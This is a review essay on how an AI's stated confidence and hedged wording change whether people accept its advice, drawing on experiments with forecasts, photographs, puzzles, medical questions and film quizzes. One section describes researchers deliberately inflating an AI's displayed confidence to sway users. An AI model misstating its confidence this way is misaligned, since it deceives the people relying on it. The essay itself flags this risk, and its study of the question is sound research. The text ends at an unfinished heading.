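In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured behaviour rather than ratings. Across 12 studies, 17,615 people made their own forecasts, mostly of sports scores, and then saw one from a statistical model or, in two of the studies, a human adviser. Some saw a single best guess, such as 45 points in a football game. Others saw the same guess with an interval around it, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. In most of the studies, they then chose whether to submit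 their own forecast or the one they had seen, with a bonus for accuracy.

In all but one study, people who saw the interval were more likely to follow the advice, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The pattern held for narrower and wider intervals, and whether or not people knew the adviser's past performance. Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons: an adviser who admits that the future is uncertain may be more believable, and people whose own guess falls outside the interval can see that their guess is probably poor.

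These results offer an underconfident adviser only limited reassurance, because the experimenters based the intervals on real data, so they were about as wide as they should have been. Nobody in these studies saw an underconfident interval, such as one labelled 75% that contained the result 95% of the time. The 2018 experiments likewise compared honest probabilities with false certainty. In one of them, people's preference for uncertain advice grew with the probability it gave. This hints that moving a high probability towards 50% could do harm, at least to how people rate the adviser.

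### From influence to better decisions

People's ratings of an adviser don't reliably show how they use the advice. In Sah and colleagues' two studies, an adviser's credibility rating correlated only modestly with the weight people gave the advice (0.44 and 0.20). When feedback was free, people rated the inaccurate adviser lower for being confident but did not give the advice significantly less weight. Price and Stone measured which adviser people preferred, and Tenney and colleagues measured whom people believed. Neither measure shows whether people made better decisions.

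Even the weight a participant gives advice is little guide to the quality of the decision unless we know whether the advice was right. If a participant without feedback starts with a guess 30 pounds off and the adviser has the exact answer, then at the average weights in the table, confident advice would leave the participant about 2 pounds off and unconfident advice 12 pounds off. If the participant instead started out exactly right and the adviser was 30 pounds off, unconfident advice would do less harm, leaving the participant about 18 pounds off rather than 28.

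Sah and colleagues made half their advisers wrong every time, so the harm and the benefit had a similar chance to occur in their experiment. With an adviser who is right 85% of the time, the harm would occur far more often than the benefit. Gaertig and Simmons's 2023 studies have a similar limitation. Intervals made people follow advice more regardless of its quality, which helps them when the adviser's forecast is better than their own and hurts them when it is worse.

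## Experiments that set an AI's stated confidence too low or too high

Experimenters can measure the harm from understated confidence by keeping an AI's answers the same and changing only the confidence it displays. Li and colleagues did this with their three advisers in the photograph task, which were all right 70% of the time and stated an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%. People benefited from all three, but understating the AI's confidence by ten points nearly halved the benefit, and overstating it by ten points reduced it by almost as much.

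### Ten points too low or too high

In the first of two experiments, 126 participants each worked with one of the advisers. They decided whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, answering once before and once after seeing the AI's choice. They practised on ten photographs and then did thirty more, without ever learning which answers were right. People working alone get about 65% of these photographs right.

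When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 57.0% of the time if it was well calibrated, 40.5% if it was underconfident and 69.6% if it was overconfident. Li and colleagues also report rates of disuse and misuse, the older terms for under-reliance and over-reliance. The disuse rate is the share of the AI's correct answers that the participant did not switch to. It was 73.0% with the calibrated AI and 83.3% with the underconfident one. Judging by the numbers, it includes photographs the participant had already got right, which would explain why it was high even with the calibrated AI. The misuse rate, which counts switches to a wrong answer, was 28.2% with the calibrated AI and 41.3% with the overconfident one.

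Because the AI was right on 21 of the 30 photographs, we can estimate from the disuse rate and the gain in accuracy how many answers the average participant changed for better and for worse.

| Average stated confidence | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 5.7 | 2.1 | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 points |

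When the AI understated its confidence, the average participant corrected about two fewer wrong answers and avoided only about half a mistake. Overstated confidence led people to follow the AI more often, but they corrected no more wrong answers and changed more than one additional right answer to a wrong one. The net loss was about the same in both cases.

Someone who is right 65% of the time, and can't tell which photographs she finds hard, should prefer the AI's answer to her own when it is marked 70% but not when it is marked 60%. The ten-point gap mattered this much because it moved the AI's average stated confidence from above her accuracy to below it. Participants probably reached about 77% accuracy with the calibrated AI, better than they or the AI would have managed alone, and about 72% with the underconfident one.

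Few participants noticed when their AI's confidence was too low or too high. After the practice photographs, they said whether their AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI chose correctly, less than the third expected from random guessing. Most thought their AI was well calibrated. They had little evidence to judge by, because without feedback they could only compare the AI's answers with their own.

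### Telling users about the miscalibration

The second experiment tested the obvious remedy of telling people which kind of AI they have. Before the practice round, 126 new participants read a page with this information. The page about the underconfident AI explained the term with the example of an AI that states 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on the page and confirm that they understood it. They then received feedback on each practice photograph, and afterwards saw how accurate they and the AI had been. They again received no feedback on the thirty main photographs.

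This time 76% of the participants with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, but they hardly used it any better. Their accuracy rose by 7.0 points, compared with 12.5 for people whose AI was calibrated. Disuse was 80.3%, not significantly lower than the 83.3% in the first experiment.

Participants who learned that the AI was better than it claimed trusted its predictions less than the other group trusted those of the calibrated AI (4.42 against 5.01 on a seven-point scale). The two AIs were right equally often, and learning that an AI is underconfident should lead people to rely on it more. People who trusted the confidence scores less also tended to trust the answers less. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, whose lack of confidence can look like a lack of skill.

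The wording of the warning may be partly to blame. It described the fault and gave an example, but didn't tell participants how much to add to the AI's percentages. Participants couldn't learn this from the practice round either, because a calibrated adviser who states 60% confidence would get at least seven out of ten answers right about 38% of the time. A direct conversion, such as "when this AI's stated confidence is 60%, it is right about 70% of the time", might have worked better. The experiment also combined the warning with feedback, so its results can't separate their effects.

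When participants were warned that the overconfident AI's confidence scores were too high, they became warier of both its good and bad answers. They changed about 1.7 right answers to wrong ones instead of 3.5, but they also corrected only about 4.1 wrong answers instead of 5.6. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 points without a warning.

### Labels that pointed the wrong way

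A second experiment found a much bigger difference between the effects of good and bad confidence labels. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people twenty logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw the answer of a simulated AI that was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. On eight puzzles its label fitted its answer, meaning it was highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. On seven the label was reversed, and on the other five the AI was moderately confident. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 20 points where the labels fitted and by 2 points where they were reversed.

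To measure how often people rejected correct advice, Fregosi and colleagues looked at cases where the participant started out wrong and the AI was right. They compared the odds of two outcomes:

$$\text{conservatism bias} = \frac{\text{odds of staying wrong despite correct advice}}{\text{odds of becoming right after correct advice}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that people rejected the correction more often than they accepted it. The ratio was 5.96 when the AI expressed low confidence, 1.44 at medium confidence and 0.53 at high confidence. The formula divides odds by odds, so 5.96 does not mean that people rejected about six corrections for each one they accepted. If 40 cases in 100 were rejections and 10 were acceptances, the odds would be 40/60 and 10/90, and the ratio would be 6, although people rejected only four corrections for each one they accepted. Still, participants who had the wrong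 answer usually kept it when correct advice was labelled low-confidence, and more often gave it up when the advice was labelled high-confidence.

When the advice was wrong, the ratio of participants who gave up a right answer to those who kept it was 0.46 at high confidence and 0.14 at low confidence. High confidence therefore made wrong advice more persuasive, though participants who started with the right answer still usually kept it.

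These results show that a low-confidence label can make people reject good advice, but the experiment didn't test an underconfident AI. On the seven miscalibrated puzzles, the AI expressed low confidence when it was right and high confidence when it was wrong, which is a failure of discrimination. The improvement of only 2 points combines both effects, so we can't infer much from it about the harm underconfidence alone would do. Every participant also saw all three kinds of label. Because eight labels fitted and seven were reversed, the labels as a whole gave participants almost no information about whether the AI was right.

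Some of the difference between 20 points and 2 may come from which puzzles happened to get which labels, rather than from the labels themselves, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Half the AI's advice was wrong, as was half the human advice in the experiments of Sah and colleagues, so confident errors could do more harm than they would with a more accurate adviser. The AI was still much more accurate than the participants. In a pilot, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. A participant who knew both accuracy rates but couldn't rely on the labels would have done best to accept the AI's answer whenever she had no firm view of her own.

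### Whether users can learn to correct for it

Users should lose less from an AI's understated confidence if they discover that its 60% really means 70%. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn this kind of correction. In each of fifty trials, their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI judged most numerous and how confident it was, and said whether the AI was right. They found out immediately whether they had judged correctly. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

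Each participant used one of four AIs. All four were right half the time, but they differed in how much confidence they typically stated when right and when wrong.

| AI | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
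| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants judged the underconfident and overconfident AIs about as well as the standard one. The reversed AI was much harder to judge, and 44% of the people who had it never learned to judge it well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Users can evidently adjust more easily to an AI whose confidence is consistently too low than to one that is less confident when it is right.

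Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people translate the AI's confidence, $c$, into their own estimate of the chance that it is right, $v$:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Both sides are log-odds, which are zero at 50% and grow without limit as a probability approaches 100%. Baseline trust is $b$. If it is positive, the person believes the AI is right more than half the time when its stated confidence is 50%. Sensitivity is $w$, how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence. A negative $w$ means the person treats high confidence as a sign of error.

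After each answer the person compares $v$ with what happened. Call the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both numbers then shift in proportion to the surprise, $g - v$:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g-v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g-v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ determine how far one surprise moves each number, and they can take different values after right and wrong AI answers.

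In the model, baseline trust in the underconfident AI starts at 0.57, so when the AI says 50%, the participant thinks it has about a 64% chance of being right. If the AI is right, the surprise is 0.36. The fitted learning rate after a right answer is 0.51, so baseline trust rises by 0.18 to about 0.75, and the participant reads the next 50% as 68%. (Sensitivity doesn't change in this case, because the log-odds of 50% are zero.) By the fiftieth trial, baseline trust had reached 2.5, so participants read 50% as about 92%. Baseline trust in the overconfident AI fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the same period.

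People learned most from the answers that revealed the AI's bias. With the underconfident AI, a correct answer shifted baseline trust more than three times as much as an equally surprising error. With the overconfident AI, errors had the larger effect.

Learning to judge the AI's answers was unusually easy in this experiment because confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. Even the standard AI was almost always right when its stated confidence was 70% or more. To judge the underconfident AI well, participants only had to discover that the dividing line was near 25% instead of 50%. An AI that is right 70% of the time with 60% stated confidence has no such dividing line, and users would need to see far more than fifty answers to detect the gap reliably.

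Participants also got feedback on every trial, which most real users don't. Someone who asks an AI a medical or legal question may not learn for months whether the answer was right, or may never learn. A user who rejects good advice may also never see how it would have turned out, so an underconfident AI could keep seeming unreliable because people don't act on what it tells them. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would be harder with late or missing feedback. They also note that their participants had no opinion of their own to compare with the AI's.

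Even when people get feedback, a short run of misleading confidence can have a lasting effect. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people judge an AI's answers to sixty invented questions and bet up to ten cents on each judgement. After each bet, people saw whether the AI had been right. One group had an AI that behaved the same way throughout. On questions 11 to 15, a second group's AI gave five right answers with only 10% to 40% confidence, while a third group's gave five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence.

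After that, the first group earned 5.2 cents a question, the second 4.2 and the third 4.0. Five right answers given with low confidence cost people nearly as much in later earnings as five confident errors, although the errors reduced their bets more. In a further test, confident errors on either mathematics or trivia questions also lowered people's bets on the other subject.

The AI that behaved consistently was underconfident, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call it calibrated. It was right 70% of the time, but the ranges from which they drew its confidence imply an average of about 57%. Its users still judged its answers correctly about 89% of the time. So participants coped well with confidence that was always somewhat low, and had more trouble when the meaning of a low percentage suddenly changed. This fits Li and Steyvers's results and suggests that an AI that is underconfident only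 on some topics may be harder to use than one that is equally underconfident on all topics.

### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

If people give too little weight to an AI's confidence even when it is accurate, perhaps the AI should overstate it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* and found that users' final answers improved.

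The researchers used four tasks with two possible answers each: identifying a painting's period, identifying the city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit posts, and guessing a person's income level from census data. Participants marked their answer on a sliding scale from certainty in one option to certainty in the other. They then saw the AI's advice marked on the same scale and could revise their answer. They earned more for confidence in right answers and less for confidence in wrong ones. The researchers told them the advice was about 80% accurate but gave no feedback on individual questions. The advice was actually the average of earlier participants' answers, which made it roughly calibrated.

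In a first round with unaltered advice, participants moved their marker only about half the time. Their accuracy improved, but they would have done better in every task by copying the advice. The last column of the table comes from an appendix to *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*.

| Task | People alone | People with advice | The advice itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art period | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
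| City | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

Vodrahalli and colleagues used this round to train a model that predicts whether a person will respond to advice and by how much. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make the predicted final answers best. If $A$ is the log-odds of the answer that the AI favours, the altered confidence is

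$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha A+\beta)}}$$

Changing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ alters the AI's stated confidence but not its choice of answer. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. Raising $\beta$ increases every percentage, and it increases the lowest ones most. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.54, for instance, 55% becomes 68%, 70% becomes 80% and 95% becomes 97%.

The researchers then recruited fifty new people for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated advice. The exaggerated advice improved participants' final accuracy in nearly all the tasks. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports improvements of about 2% to 6%, depending on the task. In a repeat with British participants, exaggeration added 8.5 points in the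 art task and 1.7 in the city task. With about 25 people in each group, the figures for single tasks are imprecise, but the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and British data.

People in these experiments seldom changed their answers when the AI stated 60% or 70% confidence, but did so much more often at 80% or 90%. Suppose a user is right 65% of the time and follows an AI only if its stated confidence exceeds her own by more than ten points. If the AI is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence, she won't change her mind. If the same AI states 76%, she follows it and gets five more questions right in every hundred. Understatement would presumably make matters worse for her, because she already ignores some good advice when the AI states its confidence accurately. But Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test an AI that understated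 its confidence.

The same reasoning can favour understatement. Imagine a second user who is also right 65% of the time but follows any advice marked above 55%. If an AI that is right 60% of the time states 60% confidence, she will replace her own answers with its less accurate ones. She would do better if it stated 54%. Vodrahalli and colleagues show in a simple mathematical model that the best distortion can go in either direction, depending on how a person weighs advice against their own opinion. A distortion chosen for the average user will therefore be wrong for many individuals. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports a related success with a different adjustment, which alters a calibrated model's probabilities according to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities and weigh gains against losses.

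Exaggeration helped in the Stanford experiments because the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it. It helped most in the art and city tasks, where the advice was 17 to 26 points more accurate than people working alone. In Li and colleagues' photograph experiment, the AI was only about five points more accurate than its users, and raising its average confidence from 70% to 80% reduced the gain in accuracy from 11.9 points to 7.2. The two studies differ in other ways, such as whether participants knew how accurate the AI was, but both results make sense if exaggeration makes people follow both right and wrong advice more often. Users who sometimes judge better than the AI would then risk abandoning correct answers.

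Deliberate exaggeration also misleads people. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method isn't suitable for practical use. Someone who would act on advice that is 80% likely to be right, but not on advice that is 70% likely to be right, needs to know which figure is true. Li and colleagues worry that companies with an interest in the outcome could adjust an AI's stated confidence to steer users into choices that harm them. Fregosi and colleagues accept that exaggeration may work as a nudge in simple settings, but warn that it could lead people to follow confident but wrong advice when the stakes are high.

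The benefit may not last, either. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that users don't change how they respond to advice, and they gave participants no feedback that might have prompted a change. Li and Steyvers did give feedback, and within fifty trials their participants had learned to discount an overconfident AI. Once users make the right correction, exaggeration no longer helps them, and it narrows the range of the AI's percentages. In the example above, advice between 55% and 95% ends up between 68% and 97%, so users have to notice smaller differences to tell a weak answer from a strong one. If many AI systems exaggerated, people might learn to read 80% as 70% everywhere, and a calibrated system that said 70% would then sound less sure than it was.

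## Hedged wording from language models and how readers respond

Language models rarely give a percentage unless asked, so most users can judge a model's confidence only from wording such as "I think" or "it's not clear, but". How much users lose from these hedges depends on how often the hedged answers are right and how readers respond to them.

### How often models hedge answers they have right

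Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They didn't ask the models how sure they were, so every hedge was spontaneous. They asked each question both in full and with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name.

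The models hedged 11.1% of their right answers and 24.7% of their wrong ones. Of the hedged answers, 36% were right, compared with 60% of the unhedged answers. The models gave about 1,170 answers, of which roughly 70 were right but hedged and roughly 390 were wrong but not hedged.

Those proportions depend heavily on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and hedges at the same two rates. In 100 answers, it would hedge about eleven right ones and leave about four wrong ones unhedged. Nearly nine in ten of its hedged answers would be right. Nobody has shown that hedging rates stay fixed as models improve, but if they do, wording that suits a weak model will make a strong one underconfident.

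Hedges also barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones. Sadi and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. For the models' wording it was 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

In *MRI-Eval*, Radau (2026) found that words such as "maybe" and "possibly" did not predict errors in language models' answers. Radau asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B the same 1,365 questions about MRI physics and scanners, without answer options. Across the 5,460 answers, hedging scored about 0.50 as a predictor of errors for every model. This implies that hedged answers were right about as often as plain ones, around 60% of the time for the GPT and Claude models and 37% for Llama.

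### What readers take the words to mean

An answer that is right 36% of the time is underconfident only if its wording suggests a lower figure. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numbers that people attach to 115 phrases from earlier psychology research. On average, people read "very likely" as 85%, "likely" as 66% and "I think" as 63%. So if the hedged answers in Sadi and colleagues' study had all begun with "I think", they would have been overconfident, hedge and all. (Some used weaker words, such as "might".)

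A count of hedges depends heavily on which phrases count as hedges. Sadi and colleagues treated "I think" as a hedge but grouped "likely" with plain statements, although people read "I think" and "likely" as almost the same probability.

The average interpretation of a hedge can hide disagreement between readers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews research which found that people broadly agree on what "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" mean, but disagree about "possible", which some take to mean almost no chance and others nearly 50%. If a model describes something with an even chance as "possible", the first group will seriously underestimate how likely it is.

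Models may not use phrases like "very likely" and "I think" the way people do. Duan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to include such phrases in its answers to science quiz questions, then calculated which number for each phrase best predicted whether the answer was right. The number was 0.355 for "very likely" and 0.710 for "I think". These numbers aren't the model's own readings of the phrases, and they probably aren't accuracy rates, since they run from exactly 0 for "likely" to exactly 1 for "absolutely certain". Their order is more informative, because people take "very likely" as stronger than "I think", but in GPT-4o's answers "I think" was the better sign of a correct answer. If that held beyond this one quiz set, readers couldn't correct for it by raising their confidence in every answer by the same amount.

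### From the model's confidence to the reader's

A model can have a fairly good estimate of its own accuracy without conveying it to the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o mini whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". People who saw only the model's written explanation then estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

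Readers were too sure of the multiple-choice answers. For GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error was 0.10 for the model's own confidence and 0.26 for its readers' estimates. Readers could also barely tell right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.59 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The model's own confidence scored 0.75.

The model was underconfident on the trivia questions. Its calibration error was 0.141, but it scored just 0.008 on a second measure, which counts only overconfidence. Readers of its ordinary explanations had a calibration error of 0.165 and scored 0.084 on the second measure. Readers were therefore less underconfident than the model, because its explanations sounded more certain than its own confidence scores.

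In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers' estimates rose and fell with the wording, much as people rate human advisers lower for saying they are not sure. The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. Readers became better calibrated and better at spotting errors with all three models.

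For the trivia model, matching reduced the readers' total error to 0.111 and the measure of excess confidence to 0.008. Most of the remaining error was apparently underconfidence that the readers had picked up from the model. It would therefore help designers to correct a model's numerical confidence, partly through training, before having the model express it in words. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three wordings to suit the same responses used to measure it.

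Telling a model to sound unsure can also change what it says. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that stick together after a collision have the same velocity. When told to explain briefly why it wasn't sure, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities and named another option as the correct answer. A reader who rejected that answer would have been reacting to a bad argument as well as a hedge. But Steyvers and colleagues got similar results when they had the models reword an existing explanation instead.

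In the multiple-choice experiments, wording that matched the model's confidence improved people's estimates but not the accuracy of the answers they chose themselves. When people departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge can alert someone to a doubtful answer, but that helps only if they can check it or have information the model lacks.

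### When hedging costs more than it saves

Participants in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment could check the engine's answers by opening its links or searching the web. The engine was right on half the questions. Each of the two hedging groups saw a mixture of plain and hedged answers. The table shows how often participants ended up with the right answer.

| Answers seen | Participants right when the engine was right | Participants right when it was wrong |
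|---|---|---|
| General hedge ("It's not clear, but…"): plain answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General hedge: hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| First-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but…"): plain answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person hedge: hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Engine that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| No engine | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Both kinds of hedge made people less accurate when the engine was right and more accurate when it was wrong. We can use the sizes of those effects to estimate how accurate an AI must be before hedging every answer does more harm than good. Let $a$ be the share of the AI's answers that are right, $L$ the accuracy that users lose when it hedges a right answer, and $G$ the accuracy they gain when it hedges a wrong one. Hedging everything changes users' accuracy by

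$$(1-a)\,G - a\,L$$

which is zero when

$$a = \frac{G}{G+L}$$

For the general hedge, $L$ is 11.7 points and $G$ is 15.2, so the break-even accuracy is 57%. For the first-person hedge, $L$ is 3.0 and $G$ is 8.4, so the break-even accuracy is 74%. Kim and colleagues also report the 92.2% figure as 92.9%, which would lower the 74% to 69%. The next table applies the formula to AIs of different accuracy.

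| The AI's accuracy | Change in users' right answers per 100, general hedge | First-person hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.8 | +2.7 |
| 70% | −3.6 | +0.4 |
| 85% | −7.7 | −1.3 |
| 95% | −10.4 | −2.4 |

If an AI hedges only some of its answers, the break-even limit applies only to those answers. The hedged answers in Sadi and colleagues' study were right 36% of the time, well below both the 57% and 74% limits, so the hedges would probably have helped readers. But if a more accurate model hedged at the same rates, its hedged answers would pass the lower limit once its overall accuracy reached about 74%, and the higher limit at about 86%.

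The calculation assumes that the two mistakes are equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, $G$ counts three times and the break-even points rise to 80% and 89%. The calculation also assumes that a hedge has the same effect however accurate the AI is. People who know that an AI is right 95% of the time might give its hedges less weight, which would reduce both the loss and the gain. The questions also had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer got the right one. With open questions, $G$ would probably be smaller, and hedging would start to do more harm than good at a lower accuracy.

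The estimates depend even more on the choice of comparison. Those above compare hedged answers with plain ones from the same engine, but plain answers may sound surer when other answers are hedged. After a plain correct answer, people in the general-hedge group were right 94.8% of the time, compared with 88.5% for people whose engine never hedged. If we compare hedged answers with those from the engine that never hedged, the general hedge breaks even at 74% instead of 57%. The first-person hedge then has no break-even point, because people were right about as often after a hedged correct answer (89.2%) as after a correct answer from the engine that never hedged (88.5%).

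When the engine was right, neither group that saw hedges did worse than the group that saw none, averaged over plain and hedged answers. So the experiment shows that people are less likely to accept a correct answer when it is hedged, but not that an engine that hedges half its answers leaves them worse off. Kim and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones only in an exploratory analysis, with four questions of each kind, so all the break-even figures are rough.

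Checking may explain why the first-person hedge did so little to turn people away from correct answers. People said they had searched the web themselves for 34% of the answers with that hedge and 23% of the plain ones. Someone who doubts a correct answer and looks it up will often come back to it, though checking takes time. People took about 23 seconds longer per question when the answer carried the general hedge.

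People who saw the first-person hedge were also less willing to use the engine again. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 for the engine that never hedged and 3.36 for the one with general hedges. One participant found the engine "very non-committal". Their reluctance was sensible because the engine was wrong half the time, and people with no engine did best overall. But if the engine were accurate, users would lose far more by abandoning it than by rejecting a few of its answers.

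### Hedging only the doubtful answers

Hedges would do little harm if they appeared only in wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which piece to place. The person can see the finished pattern but not the AI's board. If the description is vague, the AI may pick the wrong piece, and its reply may not reveal the mistake.

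In the study, 210 people read these exchanges from the human player's point of view. They judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The AI, GPT-4.1, had picked the right piece on 36% of the moves. One group read GPT-4.1's original messages. The researchers added a precise description of the piece to the messages for three other groups, and also added hedges for two of those three.

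| Messages | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With description, and hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% |

In the third row, the researchers hedged about half the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which they could do only because they knew the answers. Compared with the description alone, these hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, which was only just significant (p = 0.049). The small drop for right moves was not significant. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong moves grew by 16 points, which was significant under the looser of the two corrections for multiple tests but not the stricter one. People's probability ratings did not get significantly better at separating right moves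 from wrong ones.

For the fourth row, the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge themselves when its probabilities were widely spread. They hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. This is barely better than hedging at random, since 64% of all moves were wrong.

These hedges made the AI sound much less sure, but people's decisions did not differ significantly from those of the description-only group. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41% (p = 0.22), and acceptance of all right moves fell by 18 points (p = 0.09). The largest drop, from 87% to 49%, was for the 13 right moves that received a hedge, but Poelitz and colleagues did not test it. They conclude that such hedges "can do more harm than good", which is consistent with the data but not established by them. The data do show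 that the placement of hedges matters, because people separated right moves from wrong ones significantly better when hedges appeared only on wrong moves.

Hedging lost 37 points on right moves and gained 16 on wrong ones. Taken at face value, these figures give a break-even of about 30% in the formula above. About 31% of the hedged moves were right, so the hedges roughly broke even. That break-even is much lower than the one in the medical experiment, perhaps because these participants couldn't look up the answer. They also only said what they would do, and the AI never replied.

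### Readers who stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used experiments to study what happens when an AI gives wrong answers on subjects that people know little about. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer. Some also had access to answers from a model called Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked questions that the model nearly always got wrong.

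When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions without the AI, depending on the experiment, and 1% to 6% with it. With the AI, they gave more answers but got fewer right (9.2% of the questions, down from 27.5%), so some must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Their confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

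Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only when they were more than 50% sure. In one of these experiments, which reminded participants of the payments with every question, people without the AI declined 41% of the time and people with it declined 8% of the time. Based on the reported shares of right answers, people without the AI lost about half a cent per question on average, and people with it lost about six cents. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

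This differs sharply from the usual finding that people give advice too little weight. Participants knew little that they could check the AI's answer against, and they didn't have to give their own answer before seeing it. People in that position may accept almost anything plausible, so a system that leaves out a deserved hedge can do a lot of damage.

Participants in the experiments received almost no correct advice, so the results can't show how people treat it. Under-reliance, the mistake of rejecting a right answer, could not appear even if the same people are prone to it elsewhere. The results also don't show that it is generally bad for people to stop saying "I don't know". Under the same payments, someone who replaced "I don't know" with the answer of an AI that is right 85% of the time would earn an average of seven cents more per question. Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions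 to rule out this kind of sensible reliance, and they say nobody has tested whether people would give up "I don't know" to the same extent if the advice were usually right. Some stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

The researchers also didn't vary how sure the AI sounded. Hedging might have restored some of the missing "I don't know" answers, but the AI gave too little correct advice in the experiments for them to measure how many right answers hedging would also have led people to reject.

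## Clinical studies of correct AI advice that goes unused

Unlike the people in the film quiz, doctors have training they can use to judge an AI's answer, and clinical studies often find that they reject good advice. In two studies from 2025, most doctors who were wrong on their own were still wrong after an AI gave them the right answer. There is little evidence that this happened because the AI sounded too unsure, since few clinical studies vary how sure the AI sounds, and in one of these two the AI stated its confidence accurately.

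### Doctors who keep a wrong answer

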